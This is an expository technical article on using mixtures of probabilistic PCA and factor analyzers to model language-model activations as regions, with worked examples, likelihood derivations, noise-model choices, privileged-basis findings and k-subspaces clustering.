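# Mixtures of probabilistic PCA and factor analyzers as local linear models of neural activations

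## Why one set of principal axes may not fit neural activations

Mixtures of probabilistic principal component analyzers and mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) are closely related statistical models for high-dimensional data. Each divides the data space into regions and gives every region a centre and a few axes along which the data there mainly vary. Researchers developed both in the 1990s, largely on images and speech. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted MFAs to the activations of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and proposed regions as an alternative to the single set of directions that most earlier methods look for.

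### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Here, an activation is the vector of numbers that one layer produces for one position of the input. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a passage of twenty tokens yields twenty activations at every layer. All activations at a layer have the same length d, a few thousand in the models discussed here, so each is a point in a d-dimensional space.

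Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for each position, and every layer reads that vector and adds its output to it. Shafran and colleagues took their activations from this running vector, called the residual stream, at roughly one third and two thirds of each model's depth.

### One basis or one dictionary for the whole space

Take N activations x₁, …, x_N with mean x̄. Their covariance matrix is

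S = (1/N) Σₙ (xₙ − x̄)(xₙ − x̄)ᵀ.

The diagonal of the covariance matrix S holds the variance of each coordinate, and each other entry measures how much two coordinates vary together. For any unit vector u, uᵀSu is the variance of the activations along u.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions where this variance is largest. *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers* (Tipping and Bishop, 1999) gives the standard definition of the principal axes as the eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues. Each axis wⱼ satisfies Swⱼ = λⱼwⱼ, where λⱼ is the variance along it. Keeping R axes turns an activation x into R coordinates, wⱼᵀ(x − x̄). Multiplying each coordinate by its axis and adding the results to the mean gives an approximation x̂. No other flat R-dimensional approximation has a smaller total reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between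 x and x̂ summed over the data. Every activation shares the same mean and axes, so the axes form a global basis.

PCA by itself assigns no probabilities. A Gaussian density does:

N(x | μ, C) = (2π)^(−d/2) |C|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)).

A Gaussian density is highest at the mean μ and falls in every direction, slowly in directions where the covariance C gives a large variance and quickly where the variance is small. Surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids whose axes are the eigenvectors of C. A single Gaussian fitted to a whole data set therefore describes all of it with one ellipsoidal shape.

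A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with an encoder, a decoder and a much longer list of directions than PCA. In the notation of *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), the encoder takes an activation x and computes ReLU(Lx + b), where L and b are set by training and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its own direction and adds up the results. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few non-zero numbers, so each activation uses only a handful of the directions, which together form a sparse dictionary. This dictionary is more flexible than PCA because two activations can use quite different directions, but it is still one list for the whole space, with no record of which directions belong together. Shafran and colleagues object that a concept with several dimensions or a curved shape is spread over many dictionary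 entries, and a researcher has to decide afterwards which entries make up the concept.

### Two regions in three dimensions

Suppose activations had only three coordinates and came from two equally common regions. In region A, the first coordinate is always 10, the second varies around zero with variance 4, and the third is always zero. In region B, the first coordinate is always −10, the second is always zero, and the third varies around zero with variance 4. Each region is then a line of points, and the two lines are perpendicular and 20 units apart.

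The pooled data have their mean at the origin. Their variance along axis 1 is 100, since every activation lies ten units from the mean in that direction. Along axis 2, half the activations have variance 4 and the other half have variance 0, so the pooled variance is 2. The same holds for axis 3. No two coordinates are correlated, so the covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries 100, 2 and 2.

Global PCA therefore takes axis 1 first, which accounts for 100 of the 104 units of variance, or 96 per cent. Although this is an excellent summary by the usual measure, the coordinate along axis 1 has only two possible values, so it identifies an activation's region but not its position within that region. PCA needs both remaining axes to recover that position, and each captures variation in only half the data.

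| Description | Coordinates per activation | Error in region A | Error in region B | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global PCA, axis 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Global PCA, axes 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Global PCA, all three axes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two centroids, no axes | region label only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two centroids, one axis each | region label and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A centroid is the mean of a region. The table uses axes 1 and 2 for two-axis PCA, but choosing axis 2 over axis 3 is arbitrary. Both have variance 2, so PCA may return any direction in their plane as its second axis. An axis halfway between them would describe neither region well, leaving an error of 2 in each.

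The single Gaussian does worse than the single basis. PCA with all three axes reconstructs every point, but a Gaussian with the pooled mean and covariance is densest at the origin, where there are no activations. Its density at the centre of region A is only 61 per cent of that peak (e^(−½)).

The result in this example also depends on the distance between the regions. If the centres move in to +1 and −1, the pooled variances become 1, 2 and 2. Two-axis PCA then keeps axes 2 and 3 and discards axis 1, the only axis on which the centres differ. PCA ranks directions by variance, and the variance between regions can be the largest or smallest part of the total.

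The example is a weaker argument against a sparse dictionary. A dictionary with six directions, a positive and a negative one for each of the three axes, reconstructs every activation exactly and never needs more than two directions for any activation. But it doesn't encode the fact that activations vary along axis 2 only at the +10 end of axis 1. One would have to infer this from which dictionary entries are active together, whereas the local model includes it explicitly.

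Shafran and colleagues rely on earlier studies for evidence that real activations have this structure. Those studies found that activations cluster by meaning and that a few degrees of freedom describe most of the variation within a cluster. However, Appapogu and colleagues note that one direction is often enough to steer a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a model refuses a request. They also mention that the days of the week tend to form a circle in activation space, but two global axes can represent a circle. A concept with several dimensions therefore isn't enough to justify dividing the space into regions. The case for regions is strong only where the important axes change from one part of the space to another.

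### A density made of flat pieces

The local description generalizes to a weighted sum of K Gaussians,

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ).

Here πₖ is the share of activations that come from region k, μₖ is the region's centroid, and Cₖ is a covariance with only a few directions of substantial variance plus some noise. Probabilistic PCA and factor analysis differ in the form of this noise. Inside region k, the approximation to an activation is μₖ + Wₖz. The columns of Wₖ, the loadings, span the region's local subspace, and z holds the local coordinates. The approximation is linear in z within each region, but Wₖ differs between regions, so the full model is piecewise linear and covers a curved cloud of points with flat pieces.

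In *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Mixtures of Linear Models*, Hinton, Revow and Dayan illustrated the idea with four points on a curve, all images of the same digit under some smooth distortion. Three line segments can fit such a curve better than four tangents, one at each point, because each segment averages over a stretch of the curve. But the points alone can mislead, because a segment may join two points from separate stretches. Hinton, Revow and Dayan warned that the picture should be extended to high dimensions with care, and the warning applies more strongly to activations than to their 256-pixel images.

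A flat Gaussian also needs fewer parameters. Hinton and colleagues used the name "pancake" for a Gaussian that is wide in h directions and has the same small variance in all the others. A full covariance matrix in n dimensions has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, while a pancake needs h(2n − h + 1)/2 numbers for its directions. For 256 pixels and twenty directions, that is 4,930 numbers instead of 32,896, and the gap widens as n grows. Without some such restriction, fitting a separate covariance for each of thousands of regions would be impractical.

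One could cluster the activations and then run PCA in each cluster. Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, gave two reasons for doing both at once. Different features may be correlated in different clusters, so the right dimensionality reduction varies between clusters. Each cluster's axes also change how distance is measured, so clusters that overlap under Euclidean distance may separate when distance along those axes has less weight.

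### From vowels and digits to language models

The earliest local version of PCA that Tipping and Bishop cite dates from 1991. About two years later, in *Fast Non-Linear Dimension Reduction*, Kambhatla and Leen split data into cells, ran PCA in each, and compared the result with global PCA and five-layer neural networks. On vowel sounds, which they reduced from 32 numbers to 2, the normalized error on test data fell from 0.0060 with global PCA to 0.0031 with 45 cells. On images of faces, reduced from 50 numbers to 5, it fell from 0.458 to 0.099 with 25 cells, although the best neural network reached 0.052. The comparison slightly favours the local method because its code includes the cell number as well as the coordinates. The face test also used only 20 images.

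In another run in the same paper, Kambhatla and Leen trained on all 160 face images and, with 50 cells, reduced the error to 0.0009. With so many cells, each has only about three images. A flat plane passes exactly through any three points, so an error near zero is almost guaranteed, whatever the shape of the data.

Hinton and colleagues applied local PCA to handwritten digits, using ten local models for each digit to capture different styles of writing. Their program classified a new image by the model that reconstructed it best. This worked well, but the version with soft assignments, where several models share responsibility for an image, required the user to supply a noise variance. They also noted that PCA does not model how data vary at right angles to the subspace it finds, and suggested factor analysis as a remedy. Their follow-up paper, *Modeling the Manifolds of Images of Handwritten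 Digits*, presented one method based on PCA and one based on factor analysis.

Ghahramani and Hinton credit that follow-up with the first mixture of factor analyzers. They replaced its training procedure, which ran one approximate loop inside another, with a single exact algorithm. Tipping and Bishop then developed a version of PCA with a probability density, which factor analysis already had. They observed that without a density there was no unique way to combine several PCA models, which is why the literature had produced so many competing algorithms. In their version, one likelihood determines the centres, axes, noise and soft assignments together.

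Shafran and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to apply MFA to language models. They trained twelve mixtures, each on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text. In September 2026 another group, Appapogu and colleagues, compared ten methods, including MFA, on four language models.

### The decisions a user faces

The first step is to choose the network, layer and text that supply the activations. This choice limits everything after it, because a mixture has regions only where its training activations lie. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the model may assign an activation from elsewhere to the nearest region even when no region fits it.

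The user then chooses a noise model for a single region, in practice that of either probabilistic PCA or factor analysis. Next, the user chooses a rule for assigning activations to regions, either by distance to the local subspace or by probability, and then a fitting algorithm with a starting point. The user must set the number of regions, K, and the number of axes per region, R (the rank), before fitting, but can judge them only afterwards. Ghahramani and Hinton left both choices to the user and suggested trying several values and comparing the likelihood on held-out data. Shafran and colleagues kept R at 10 for their twelve large mixtures, partly to keep training tractable, and varied K from about 1,000 to 32,000.

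After fitting the model, the user has to work out what the activations in a region have in common, and whether PCA or a sparse dictionary would have shown the same thing with less effort. Finally, the user changes activations inside the running network, along a region's axes or towards its centroid, to check whether the output changes as they would expect from their interpretation of that region.

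## Choosing the model of a single region: probabilistic PCA or factor analysis

Probabilistic PCA and factor analysis describe a region with the same equation and differ only in its noise term. An activation x in the region is

x = Wz + μ + ε.

Here μ is the region's centroid, W is the d × R matrix of loadings, z holds the R local coordinates and ε is noise. The local coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so the lengths of the loadings set the scale of the variation. The noise is also Gaussian with mean 0 and is independent of z. The model generates an activation by starting at the centroid, moving a random distance along each loading, and adding noise to each of the activation's d coordinates.

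Sums of independent Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so x has the density N(x | μ, C) with

C = WWᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is the covariance of the noise. The term WWᵀ adds variance only within the local subspace, while Ψ adds some in every direction.

In factor analysis, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with a separate variance ψᵢ for each of the d coordinates. Because Ψ is diagonal, any correlation between coordinates must come from WWᵀ, and each ψᵢ is the variance that coordinate i does not share with the rest. Probabilistic PCA uses one noise variance σ² for all coordinates, so Ψ = σ²I. Tipping and Bishop point out that ordinary PCA, unlike factor analysis, treats variance and covariance alike. It ranks directions by their variance, whether that variance comes from one coordinate or from hundreds that vary together.

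### Why plain PCA defines no density

Plain PCA does not define a probability density over activations. Its reconstruction error E² depends only on an activation's distance from the subspace. The function exp(−E²/2σ²) therefore falls off away from the subspace but stays constant along it, so its integral is infinite and no constant factor can bring it to 1. As σ² goes to zero in probabilistic PCA, the projection becomes that of plain PCA, but at σ² = 0 the covariance C has no inverse and the formula for the density is undefined.

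A mixture needs these densities because it compares regions at each activation. Suppose an activation lies exactly in region A's subspace but 1,000 units from A's centroid, and slightly off region B's subspace but only one unit from B's centroid. Reconstruction error favors A because it is zero for A and positive for B. Choosing B requires knowing how far A extends along its own axes, which reconstruction error does not measure. Hinton and colleagues based their soft assignments on the exponential above, whereas probabilistic PCA estimates both the spread along each axis and the noise variance from the data.

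### The maximum-likelihood solution

For N activations with covariance matrix S, the log-likelihood of a single region is

L = −(N/2) { d ln 2π + ln|C| + tr(C⁻¹S) }.

The term ln|C| penalizes a density that spreads over too much space, and the trace penalizes one that is too narrow for the data. The best μ is the mean of the activations. For probabilistic PCA, the best W and σ² also have explicit formulas. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the eigenvalues of S, then

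σ² = (λ_{R+1} + … + λ_d) / (d − R) and W = U(Λ − σ²I)^{1/2} Q.

The columns of U are the R leading eigenvectors of S, Λ is a diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues, and Q is any R × R rotation. Setting Q = I for now makes each loading an eigenvector scaled to length √(λⱼ − σ²).

Suppose a region has five coordinates with eigenvalues 9, 4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and the model has rank 2. The noise variance is the average of the last three eigenvalues, 1.0. The loadings have lengths √(9 − 1) = 2.83 and √(4 − 1) = 1.73, where we subtract 1 because the noise already adds one unit of variance in every direction, including those of the loadings. The fitted model reproduces the variances 9 and 4 exactly and replaces 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 with their average.

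Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, proved that this is the global maximum. At any maximum the gradient with respect to W is zero, which leads to SC⁻¹W = W. Writing W as a set of perpendicular unit vectors uⱼ with lengths lⱼ, up to a rotation, turns this condition into

Suⱼ = (σ² + lⱼ²)uⱼ.

Every loading of non-zero length must therefore be an eigenvector of S, with lⱼ² = λⱼ − σ².

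It remains to show which eigenvectors to keep. After substitution, the likelihood depends only on the discarded eigenvalues, and maximizing it means minimizing

ln(average of the discarded λ) − average of (ln λ).

This quantity is zero when the discarded eigenvalues are equal and grows as they spread out, so they should be neighbours in the ordered list. Since lⱼ² cannot be negative, every retained eigenvalue must exceed σ², the average of the discarded ones. The smallest eigenvalue can't exceed that average, so it must be discarded. The discarded eigenvalues are neighbours and include the smallest, so they are the d − R smallest.

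In the example, the discarded values 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.014 for this quantity. The model's log-likelihood per activation is only 0.02 lower than that of a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. No other pair of axes is a candidate. Keeping 9 and 1.2, for instance, would raise the noise variance to 1.93, which is more than the kept value of 1.2.

Statisticians had found in the 1950s that the stationary points of the likelihood correspond to eigenvectors of S, but had not shown that the leading eigenvectors give the maximum. Tipping and Bishop showed this, and also that the other combinations of eigenvectors give saddle points. An iterative algorithm for a single region therefore has no inferior local maximum to converge to, but this is not guaranteed for a mixture of several regions.

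Factor analysis has no closed-form solution, so an algorithm has to adjust W and Ψ in turn. Its factors can also change completely when the rank changes. In probabilistic PCA, going from rank 2 to rank 3 keeps the first two axes and adds a third, although the lengths of the first two change slightly because the noise variance falls (from 1.0 to 0.9 in the example).

### Shrinkage

An activation does not determine its local coordinates exactly, since noise may have caused part of its offset from the centroid. Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian distribution for z with mean

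⟨z⟩ = M⁻¹Wᵀ(x − μ), where M = WᵀW + σ²I.

This posterior mean is the usual estimate of the local coordinates. The uncertainty around it, with covariance σ²M⁻¹, is the same for every activation.

Suppose an activation in the example lies 3 units from the centroid along the first axis and 2 along the second, which is one standard deviation in each case. Its posterior mean is (0.94, 0.87). Multiplying these values by the lengths of the loadings gives a reconstruction at 2.67 and 1.5 units, so the original coordinates have been multiplied by 8/9 and 3/4. In general the factor is (λⱼ − σ²)/λⱼ, the share of the variance along axis j that is not noise. A coordinate shrinks by 1 per cent if the variance along its axis is a hundred times the noise variance, and by ten elevenths if it is 1.1 times the noise variance.

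Shrinkage gives the most probable z, but it makes the reconstruction worse. In the example it adds an average of 1/9 + 1/4 = 0.36 to a squared error of 3.0, an increase of 12 per cent. Tipping and Bishop give a correction,

x̂ = W(WᵀW)⁻¹M⟨z⟩ + μ.

Here M multiplies the two coordinates by 9 and 4, and (WᵀW)⁻¹ divides them by 8 and 3. The resulting factors of 9/8 and 4/3 cancel the shrinkage, so the corrected reconstruction is the point in the local subspace closest to x and has the same error as ordinary PCA.

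For factor analysis, the posterior mean is

⟨z⟩ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ).

The matrix Ψ⁻¹ divides each coordinate by its own noise variance, so noisy coordinates have little influence on z. Shafran and colleagues reconstruct activations from this posterior mean without correcting for shrinkage, which therefore accounts for part of the reconstruction error they report. To minimize squared error, one can instead project x − μ perpendicularly onto the local subspace, using W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(x − μ).

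### A single loading has no fixed meaning

The density depends on W only through WWᵀ. Replacing W by WQ, where Q is a rotation, gives (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, so no amount of data can distinguish W from WQ in either factor analysis or probabilistic PCA. The data determine the subspace that the loadings span and the variance within it, but not the individual loadings.

In the example, the two loadings are (2.83, 0) and (0, 1.73) when written along the first two axes. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (2, 1.22) and (−2, 1.22). The new loadings both have length 2.35 and meet at 117 degrees, but they define the same density as the original pair. A researcher who examined only the first new loading might mistake a blend of two independent kinds of variation for a single concept.

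A convention removes most of the ambiguity. For probabilistic PCA, Tipping and Bishop recover the principal axes from the eigenvectors of the small matrix WᵀW. For the rotated loadings, this matrix has 5.5 on the diagonal and −2.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 8 and 3, the squared lengths of the original loadings, and multiplying W by the eigenvectors restores those loadings. The sign of each axis remains arbitrary, and so do the directions of axes with equal eigenvalues. For factor analysis, one can use the same matrix, or WᵀΨ⁻¹W to account for the noise. Either choice makes the axes reproducible but not necessarily meaningful. For example, two concepts that vary independently and equally in a region could lie along any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane.

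Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that only the span of W is meaningful. They initialize the loadings randomly, fit them by gradient descent, and describe no convention for orienting them afterwards, so another run could find the same subspace with different loadings. Their classification of individual loadings as semantic or syntactic therefore depends on the rotation Q. Their test of whether an activation's nearest neighbours in local coordinates share a concept does not, because rotations preserve distances.

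### Rotating and rescaling the coordinates

Q rotates the local coordinates z, but the activations themselves can also be transformed, and the two models then behave differently. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix A changes the loadings to AW and the noise covariance to AΨAᵀ. If A rescales each coordinate separately, a diagonal Ψ stays diagonal, so factor analysis gives an equivalent solution, but probabilistic PCA generally does not. If A is a rotation, a noise covariance of σ²I stays the same, so probabilistic PCA gives an equivalent solution, but factor analysis generally does not.

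Suppose, for example, that a region has four coordinates. The first three each have variance 2, and each pair of them has covariance 1. The fourth is independent of them and has variance 100. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 100, 4, 1 and 1. Probabilistic PCA and factor analysis may each use one loading vector.

| Data | Loading in probabilistic PCA | Loading in factor analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
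| Original coordinates | (0, 0, 0, 9.9) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Coordinate 4 divided by ten | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Coordinates 3 and 4 rotated by 45 degrees | (0, 0, 7, 7) | about (0, 0, 7, 7) |

With the original coordinates, probabilistic PCA fits its only loading to the fourth coordinate, which has the most variance. Factor analysis assigns that variance to ψ₄ and uses the loading for what the other three coordinates have in common. Dividing the fourth coordinate by ten completely changes the probabilistic PCA loading but leaves the factor analysis loading as it was. After the rotation, probabilistic PCA finds the same direction as before, now split between two coordinates, but factor analysis can no longer treat the large variance as noise in a single coordinate and has to fit its loading to that variance.

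The choice therefore depends on whether the individual coordinates of an activation are meaningful. Factor analysis is the natural model if they are like readings from separate instruments, but it is hard to defend if the axes are arbitrary, because its description of the data changes with the axes.

### Does the residual stream have preferred coordinates?

The design of a transformer gives no reason to expect preferred coordinates in its residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices that training can set freely. One could rotate the residual stream and adjust all those matrices to compensate, and the network would have the same outputs but different coordinates. If training produced one of these equivalent networks at random, every feature would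 be spread over many coordinates.

They trained a language model with 200 million parameters and found otherwise. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, beyond ±6, somewhere in a test batch of 128 passages. They also computed the kurtosis of the numbers within each activation, which equals 3 for Gaussian values and rises when a few values are much larger than the rest. It was far above 3, but after a random rotation of the same activations it was almost exactly 3, so the extreme values had lined up with individual coordinates.

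The network did not need this alignment. Elhage and colleagues replaced the normalization step with one that does not depend on the coordinates, then rotated the whole trained model. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by less than it differs between models trained from different random starting points. They also trained models with fixed rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was close to 3.

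The remaining possible cause was Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which scales each parameter's update based on the recent size of its gradient. Elhage and colleagues did not consider this proven, but later experiments support it. According to *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a small language model trained with stochastic gradient descent, which has no such scaling, develops no preferred coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a version of Adam that does its scaling in rotated coordinates, which almost eliminated the extreme values.

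These findings favour different models for different aims. Two networks with identical behaviour can differ by a rotation of the residual stream. Probabilistic PCA would find the same regions in both, but factor analysis might not, which counts against it if the aim is to explain what the network computes. If the aim is the best statistical description of one particular network, the model has to work with the coordinates that training produced. In a network trained with Adam, some of those coordinates behave differently from the others, and factor analysis can use that difference.

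The argument for factor analysis may be weaker for networks trained with other optimizers. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) predicts that Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts its steps over whole matrices instead of parameter by parameter, does not depend on the coordinates inside an attention head. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was pretrained with a variant of Muon. However, Muon users typically still train the embeddings with Adam, and the embeddings write directly into the residual stream, so some preference for individual coordinates could survive.

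Direct comparisons are scarce. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than models fine-tuned with Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two. Fine-tuning changes an existing network only modestly, so this is weak evidence about networks trained with Muon from the start.

### Coordinates with extreme values

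An extreme coordinate favours factor analysis when it varies widely and independently of the others, like the fourth coordinate in the table. Ghahramani and Hinton had this case in mind when they wrote that PCA is not robust to independent noise in the features. If the coordinate's value is large but steady, the centroid accounts for it and both models fit the region equally well. If several extreme coordinates rise and fall together, factor analysis needs a loading for their shared variation, just as probabilistic PCA does.

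The largest values in language models occur at only a few positions in a text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) documents them in many model families, including LLaMA3-8B. *House of Cards* (2024) reports them in both the Llama-3 family and Gemma-2-2B at the special token that marks the beginning of a text. In Llama-3 they appear suddenly in an early layer and persist almost to the last one. If Llama-3.1-8B follows this pattern, both layers that Shafran and colleagues studied probably lie in that range. In Gemma-2 the values rise gradually and then fall.

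Neither noise model handles such rare values well. Suppose a coordinate has variance 1 at ordinary positions but takes the value 300 at one position in a thousand, so that its overall variance is about 91. Factor analysis would treat nearly all of this variance as noise and so disregard the coordinate at the other 999 positions, where its variation may be informative. Probabilistic PCA would probably use one of its axes for the coordinate. It is better to exclude these rare positions before fitting, or to check afterwards that the mixture has assigned them to a separate region.

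Papers also disagree about whether extreme values are noise. *S2D* (2026) reviews the work on Adam and concludes that the size of these values is mostly an avoidable by-product of training. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) instead treats them as part of a rescaling mechanism that transformers need. Networks with a built-in substitute for that mechanism trained well with much smaller activations, even with Adam. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that extreme coordinates in the last layer of many models serve to raise the probability of frequent words.

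These accounts are compatible if the network uses a large value in some direction and Adam aligns that direction with a coordinate. Large variance in a coordinate would then be a poor reason to dismiss it as noise. Factor analysis might leave a useful signal out of the local coordinates because the signal is concentrated in a single activation coordinate.

An alternative is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and then use probabilistic PCA. This stops a few coordinates from dominating the axes and keeps the explicit solution. It also changes the meaning of the reconstruction error, because each coordinate's error is now measured relative to its standard deviation.

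### One noise matrix for all regions

Shafran and colleagues use factor analysis with one diagonal matrix Ψ for all regions, as Ghahramani and Hinton did. Tipping and Bishop's mixture instead gives each region its own σ². Ghahramani and Hinton interpreted the shared matrix as sensor noise, which should be the same in every region if the same instruments record all the data. They mentioned in a footnote that each region could have its own matrix, but that this would change the interpretation.

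Activations have no sensor noise, because a researcher can read them from the network exactly. With ten axes in a space of thousands of dimensions, Ψ mostly represents real variation that the axes leave out. Sharing Ψ across regions means assuming that each coordinate has the same amount of leftover variation in every region. That seems doubtful for the regions Shafran and colleagues describe, since some contain a single word in different contexts and others cover a topic as broad as films.

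A small region with unusual noise can distort the shared matrix. Suppose 1 per cent of activations belong to a region where one coordinate has a leftover variance of 1,000, and that variance is 1 everywhere else. The shared estimate is the weighted average, about 11, which is eleven times too large for 99 per cent of the activations and about ninety times too small for the rest. The model can compensate in the unusual region only by using one of that region's ten loadings on that coordinate. The noise variances also enter each region's responsibility for an activation, so the error can affect which activations a region receives.

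Sharing Ψ does have a practical advantage, because estimating thousands of variances separately for every region takes a lot of data. Tipping and Bishop fitted Gaussians without loadings to 38 measurements of viruses, each with 18 coordinates. The version with a separate variance for each coordinate had a higher error on new data (19.6) than the version with a single variance (18.6). With 32,000 regions, many could have too few activations to support their own diagonal matrix. A single σ² per region is much easier to estimate and still lets some regions be tighter than others.

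Shafran and colleagues compared their mixtures with global PCA and with a single factor analyzer, but not with a mixture of probabilistic PCA models, so their results don't show which noise model suits activations better. A user can test this by fitting both mixtures with the same number of regions and axes and comparing their likelihood on held-out activations. Repeating the comparison after a random rotation of the data would show how much factor analysis gains from the original coordinates, because the rotation doesn't affect probabilistic PCA apart from chance variation in the fitting. If factor analysis fits better only before the rotation, its advantage came from the coordinates that training happened to favour.

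## Assigning activations to regions: nearest subspace or highest likelihood

A model with several regions needs a rule for assigning each activation to a region. The nearest-subspace rule chooses the region that reconstructs the activation with the smallest error. The likelihood rule chooses the region most likely to have produced the activation. This likelihood also depends on the activation's distance from the region's centroid, the region's spread and how common the region is. The two rules often agree, but they can divide the same data very differently.

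### k-subspaces and VQPCA

The basic algorithm for the nearest-subspace rule is k-subspaces, a generalization of k-means clustering. In k-means, one alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of K centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points. In k-subspaces, subspaces replace the centres:

1. Divide the activations into K starting clusters.
2. Fit an R-dimensional subspace to each cluster by PCA.
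3. Reassign each activation to the subspace that reconstructs it best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no activation changes cluster.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering*, analysed a version in which every subspace passes through the origin. If the columns of Uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning subspace k, the quantity to minimize is

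Σₖ Σ_{x in cluster k} ‖x − UₖUₖᵀx‖².

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from x to subspace k is ‖x‖² − ‖Uₖᵀx‖², so the nearest subspace is also the one onto which x has the longest projection. Neither refitting the subspaces nor reassigning activations to them can increase the total squared distance, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the data. The algorithm therefore stops, provided that an activation keeps its current subspace in a tie, but it may stop at a poor division.

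*k-Plane Clustering* (Mangasarian and Bradley, 1998) proposed an early related algorithm in which each cluster has a plane with one dimension fewer than the whole space. *K-plane clustering*, in the documentation of the sparse-plex software library, gives the refitting step. If a cluster's n points are the columns of a matrix Y, the best plane is the set of all x with wᵀx = b, where w is the eigenvector of Y(I − 11ᵀ/n)Yᵀ with the smallest eigenvalue, 1 is a column of ones, and b is the average of wᵀx over the cluster. The matrix is n times the cluster's covariance, so this is PCA with every axis kept except the last.

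Mangasarian and Bradley clustered data from breast cancer patients around planes and obtained groups with well-separated survival curves, which k-means did not produce. But such planes are far too flexible for activations. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, any 4,000 points lie exactly on some plane of 3,999 dimensions, so a cluster of that size always has zero error.

The regions in this reference have centroids, and the version of k-subspaces that also uses centroids is VQPCA. The name combines PCA with vector quantization, which replaces each vector with the number of the cell it falls in. In an earlier paper, Kambhatla and Leen assigned each point to the nearest centroid by Euclidean distance and ran PCA only afterwards, so the axes did not affect the cells. Their 1997 paper, *Dimension Reduction by Local Principal Component Analysis*, developed the approach further and reported that local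 linear methods outperformed neural networks on speech and images.

Tipping and Bishop describe a version that uses reconstruction error. It starts with K randomly chosen data points as centroids and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then finds the principal axes of each cluster, reassigns each point to the region that reconstructs it best, moves the centroids to the new means, and repeats. The error for region k is

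Eₖ² = ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖Uₖᵀ(x − μₖ)‖².

Suppose the data fill two parallel lines, y = 0 and y = 1, evenly from x = −10 to x = 10. With two clusters, k-means cuts both lines in half at x = 0, because the points differ far more in x than in y. VQPCA with one axis per region can give each line its own region, with no error. But if VQPCA starts from the left and right halves, the best axis for each half is the same line, y = ½. Every point is then half a unit from both axes, so no reassignment reduces the error, and the algorithm stops with an average squared error of 0.25.

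### When k-subspaces finds the true clusters

Finding the division with the lowest total error is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Wang and colleagues proved that k-subspaces nevertheless recovers the true clusters, with high probability, under four conditions:

- The data contain no noise. Every point lies exactly in one of K subspaces through the origin, at a random position on the unit sphere within that subspace.
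- Each cluster has enough points for its dimension, and each dimension is at least of the order of log N, where N is the number of points.
- No two subspaces are too similar. Their affinity, which is the root mean square of the cosines of the angles between them, is at most ½.
- The starting clusters are already close to the true ones.

The affinity is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share two axes and are otherwise perpendicular have an affinity of √(2/10) ≈ 0.45, which is low enough for the theorem to apply. With three shared axes the affinity is about 0.55, which is too high. Two regions with the same axes but different centroids, like the parallel lines above, have an affinity of 1, so the theorem does not cover them.

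The condition on the starting clusters is strict when there are many regions. For clusters of equal size and dimension and an affinity of ½, it allows at most N/(200K²) points in the wrong cluster. With two clusters, the limit is one point in 800. With 1,000 clusters and 100 million activations, the limit is half a point, so every point would have to start in the correct cluster. Lower affinities raise the limit at most fourfold.

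These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for k-subspaces to succeed. Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three, six and nine subspaces in 300 dimensions. It found the correct clusters within ten passes when they used their own starting method, but got stuck at a local minimum on one data set when started at random. However, their starting method compares every pair of points, and 100 million activations form about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs.

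Liu, Wang and Balzano (2026), in *A Concentration Inequality for the Covariance Matrix of an Arbitrary Subset*, bounded the share of points put in the wrong cluster when noisy data follow a mixture of probabilistic PCA models, with every centroid at the origin and a signal variance of 1 along every axis. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as (1 − a²)/δ, where a is the largest affinity between two subspaces and δ is the largest standard deviation of the noise. For clusters of equal size, if this ratio exceeds some constant times K√(d/R), the share of points in the wrong cluster is at most another constant times the cube root of K√(d/R) divided by the ratio.

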